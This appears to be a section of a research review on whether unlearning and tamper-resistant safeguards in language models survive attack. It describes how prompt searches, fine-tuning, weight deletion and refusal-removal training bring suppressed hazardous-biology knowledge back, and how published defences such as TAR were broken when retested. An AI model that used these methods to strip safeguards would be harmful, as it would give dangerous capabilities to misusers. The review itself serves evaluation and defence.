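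Their next argument concerns optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues had searched for a string of text that, placed before each question, raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string could contain the answers. Choosing one option out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so answering 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

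The string has 100 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, from a vocabulary of about 32,000. It can therefore hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The second number is the most information the string could hold, and does not measure what it contains. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. They did not use the other 1,267 questions in the search, so the string could contain those answers only if the search had somehow extracted them from the models while working on the six. The unlearned model would also have to use the string as an answer key and find the right entry for each question. It is much more likely that the string worked as its designers intended, by preventing RMU's noise from starting.

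In a more convincing experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test itself until it overfitted, then optimised a string on that model using seven questions. When they gave the string to the original Llama, which had not gone through unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. Using only seven questions again limits how much knowledge the string could carry, and it may instead have helped a small model use what it already knew. Either way, the rise could not have come from undoing unlearning, so a similar rise in an unlearned model is a poor measure of hidden knowledge unless evaluators also try the string on the original.

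The measured accuracy also depends on the answer format. The 53.9% came from comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Feng and colleagues had the model write out its answers, accuracy with the same attack was only 26.3%. Similarly, fine-tuning returned accuracy to the original level when they compared letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, especially for NPO. They also searched for the shortest text that would make a model produce the right answer. When the model had to write the answer out, eliciting it was harder after RMU than in the original model, but easier after NPO.

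Poor written answers are only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone when the model still picks the right letter on half of the multiple-choice questions, since it must be getting that information from somewhere. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who does not know how the developer unlearned a model may therefore fine-tune it on a different format and underestimate how much knowledge is left.

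### What a failed attack leaves open

Deeb and Roger tested whether their attack could miss hidden facts by building a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. During unlearning, they also trained it to keep other birthdays, so that it could not refuse to give any. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on those it was trained to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

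The attack passed this test, but Deeb and Roger expect that it could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Reversing the hiding for some facts would then not recover the others.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, produced a partial version of this problem. They randomly divided the WMDP questions into three groups, A, B and C. They first made the model unlearn A while keeping B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. They hypothesized that ordinary unlearning suppresses everything through one mechanism, which fine-tuning can switch off, and that unlearning in layers creates several.

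Fine-tuning on questions from C raised accuracy on A to 43% with ordinary RMU, but only to 26%, close to chance, with the layered version. An evaluator who had only the questions in C might have concluded that the knowledge in A was gone. But when Qian and colleagues fine-tuned the layered model on running text about C, accuracy on A rose to 36%, and with running text about B it rose to 44%. Running text may contain facts that the questions do not, so some of this gain could be new learning. The layers gave no protection in the opposite direction, where fine-tuning on questions from A raised accuracy on C to 50%, compared with 45% for ordinary RMU. The result of the test therefore depends on which facts the evaluator uses for fine-tuning and whether they are in questions or running text.

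### Why unrelated text revives knowledge

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that harmless text on a related subject loses most of its advantage in restoring unlearned knowledge when every dataset gets the same amount of fine-tuning and is judged by its best result along the way. They were repeating experiments from the BLUR benchmark, which had supported the view that harmless data restores knowledge because its subject is related. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum"-style filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

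They argue that the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more than their subject. They had a Llama-2-7B model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then compared how well two sets of fine-tuning data restored the full names of authors from that group. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. The second set restored the forgotten names much more effectively after all three unlearning methods. After enough unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set restored nothing, even with prolonged fine-tuning.

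This result also helps answer the objection that fine-tuning teaches the forgotten knowledge again instead of recovering it. Only the first set contained the forgotten names, because its questions mentioned the authors. If the models had been learning the names again, the first set should have worked better.

According to Yoon and colleagues, the effect arises because unlearning suppresses an answer's stock phrasing more than the fact that follows it. An answer in TOFU consists of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the model's error rose faster on the phrase than on the name. Fine-tuning on sentences of the same form restored the phrase, and the name came back with it.

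The explanation fits TOFU best, because TOFU's questions are very uniform and the model learned the facts by fine-tuning. It is harder to test on hazardous biology. In BLUR's version of WMDP, the texts closest in subject were also the closest in wording, so the two explanations predict the same order. The main experiments did not include RMU, which works by adding noise and may fail for a different reason.

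For TOFU, though, the explanation led to a working remedy. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that unlearning could not succeed just by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rephrased questions, fine-tuning on the name questions no longer restored the forgotten names, and the model kept more of its knowledge about the other authors.

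## Comparisons across many models, and tests of safeguards built to resist tampering

The experiments described so far each covered only a few unlearned models and used different base models, attacks and measures, so it is hard to tell whether tampering attacks generally recover more than prompt attacks or just happened to work better on the methods tested. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same 11 attacks on 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

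The study used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. It tested eight versions from each method, saved at different stages of unlearning, and one model published by another group. It then ran eleven attacks on them. Five changed only the prompt. Four of those searched automatically for text that would bring the knowledge back, and the fifth used a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. Each attack had to work on every question, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer to a particular question.

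### The unlearning score

A method can bring WMDP-Bio accuracy down to 25% simply by ruining the model. Che and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of utility from the loss of hazardous knowledge. If W and W′ are the WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after unlearning, and U and U′ the utility before and after, then

unlearning score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] ÷ (W − 0.25).

Half of the utility figure comes from MT-Bench, a test of written answers, and the rest from two multiple-choice tests. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that has dropped to chance on WMDP-Bio and lost no utility.

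Representation rerouting, a method related to RMU, had the highest score. It trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original model's. It cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.96.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method. The original model scored 0.70.

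| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
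| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Prompting alone raised the rerouted model's accuracy by two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40 points, recovering about 91% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Only TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the safeguard will survive real ones, resisted the attacks. But the TAR model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and could barely write a coherent answer.

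Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning or fewer undid every method that preserved utility, though their appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps. Even a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology, too little to teach the answers, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also took little computation. By the researchers' count, it needed at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model, compared with 630 to about 25,000 forward passes for the automated prompt searches. These counts are only a rough measure of computation, because the attacks used texts of different lengths.

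One weakness of the unlearning score is that it measures hazardous knowledge only through multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied 12 unlearning methods to the same base model and tested the resulting models on WMDP questions that required open-ended answers. After Erasure of Language Memory, which Che and colleagues had given an unlearning score of 0.95, 38% of the replies still agreed with the correct answer, compared with 70% for the original model.

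### Which models need tampering tests

Tampering is a direct threat to any model whose weights outsiders can download or steal. A company that sells fine-tuning can limit the kinds of training it offers, screen the data and test the resulting model before anyone uses it. The threat is harder to judge for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful there too, much as engineers test a building under heavier loads than they expect it to bear. For each model, they compared the stronger of two types of fine-tuning attack with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack, which it kept secret from the co-authors outside the institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models. Milder tampering,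 such as deleting a few weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, also helped to predict how well prompt attacks would work on a model, though the correlations were weaker for the institute's attack.

This is weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because all of them came from one base model and 64 were versions produced by just eight methods. The original Llama model, which was not among the 65, did not fit the pattern, since the best prompt attack raised its accuracy to 0.75 and the best tampering attack only to 0.71. Most of the tampering results on WMDP-Bio also weakly predicted the models' performance on the institute's own test of biological capability.

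It is also unclear which tampering attack best predicts how well a model resists prompt attacks. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to prompt attacks was more closely associated with resistance to relearning from hazardous text than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Che and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on unrelated text was one of the better predictors.

Even with a perfect correlation, a failed tampering test would not prove that a prompt could recover the knowledge, because fine-tuning may recover knowledge that no prompt can. Five prompt attacks recovered almost nothing from the rerouted model. If its developer kept the weights secure, offered no fine-tuning and watched for misuse, that resistance to prompts might be enough protection without completely removing the knowledge. A failed tampering test is then a reason to search harder for a working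 prompt. A passed test is more informative, since an attacker limited to prompts will rarely do better than one who can retrain the model.

### Retesting safeguards described as durable

TAR's developers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks. The developers of representation noising reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published models using only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed their models could withstand.

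The original test of representation noising always used the fine-tuning data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. In two of the original test settings, the worst run made the model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama-2 model without the safeguard. For TAR, they repeated three attacks with new random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Each attack exceeded 60% at least once in five tries. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, but an attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best outcome.

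Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, and minor changes to the training settings made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. The first version of the TAR model failed even without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the answer from the full reply.

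A second version of TAR fixed this problem but damaged the model's general abilities. The model gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and solved 4.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so a developer who checked utility with MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about safeguards, similar to rating a safe as able to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

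### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences, against nine tampering attacks. Because results are sensitive to settings, they tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. A grading program scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing they were.

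A result counted only if the attacked model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this cap, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be much help. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, the worst attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. In shorter searches, a 32-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model were as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

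Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three base models, and none withstood the whole set of attacks while preserving utility. Some helped against a weaker attack that used a short training run and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned it for this attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and limits what customers can do, but people who download the weights face no such limits.

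TamperBench measures refusal rather than knowledge. A convincing reply may still be wrong, and the developers of most of these models never tried to remove the knowledge behind it. The results therefore count against claims that a safeguard will survive release, but they don't show whether unlearning can work. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that safeguards against fine-tuning can also be weak against attacks that need no training.

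### Filtering the training data

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent models from learning it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords on hazardous biology. This strict filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier to put some of them back in the last stage of training. For comparison, they also trained an unfiltered model of the same design on the same amount of text.

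O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training much longer than unfiltered models protected with circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). They report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, with no loss of ability outside biology.

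Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gave a cleaner comparison, because general text can teach a model little about hazardous biology. It quickly undid circuit breaking, reviving knowledge the models had once learned, but left the scores of the filtered models unchanged because they had never learned it. Earlier experiments on hazardous biology had lacked this control.

Because the filtered models passed, failures elsewhere are also more meaningful. If every model failed after a few steps of fine-tuning, whatever it had learned before, failure would be poor evidence that unlearning had left knowledge behind.

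O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. Accuracies of 60% or more after an attack are too high for answer length alone to explain. A score around 45%, like that of the first TAR model in chat format, could come from answer length alone, so it is weaker evidence of hazardous knowledge.

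Resistance to 10,000 steps is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking did, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and hazardous information in the prompt at once.

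The models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. It is uncertain how well filtering would work in a model that can infer more from the remaining data. Scale AI reports that in open-weight biology models such as Evo 2, harmful knowledge may persist after developers filter out data on dangerous pathogens, and that fine-tuning and probes can recover it. Developers who filter the data therefore still need to test the finished model.

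### Tests before release

OpenAI ran a large tampering test before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security, then measured what it could do. They did not test whether hazardous knowledge was gone. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

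The first step, training the model to stop refusing, brought its refusal rate close to zero and preserved its general abilities. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the model prepared for release scored zero because it refused to reply, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the human experts.

Further training in biology and web browsing improved gpt-oss-120b more, but it still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of four internal biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It also did worse than o3 in computer security. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI, its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level either. The results contributed to the decision to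 release the model.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with rival open-weight models and found it only slightly better at biology. They had not fine-tuned the rivals, so even this may overstate what gpt-oss-120b added. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several of the biology datasets used in training, yet gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without the halving. Reducing the amount of biology evidently has much less effect than a thorough attempt to remove the hazardous part, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

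OpenAI evaluated its own product but invited outside reviewers. One of them, the evaluation group METR (2025), examined the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion OpenAI drew from the published scores.

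By 2026, pre-release testing was also a matter of government policy. A US executive order of June 2 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described a developer's approach to releasing open-weight models, combining safety testing, staged releases and research into separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for a more specific test, before any open release, of how well a model resists the removal of its guardrails.
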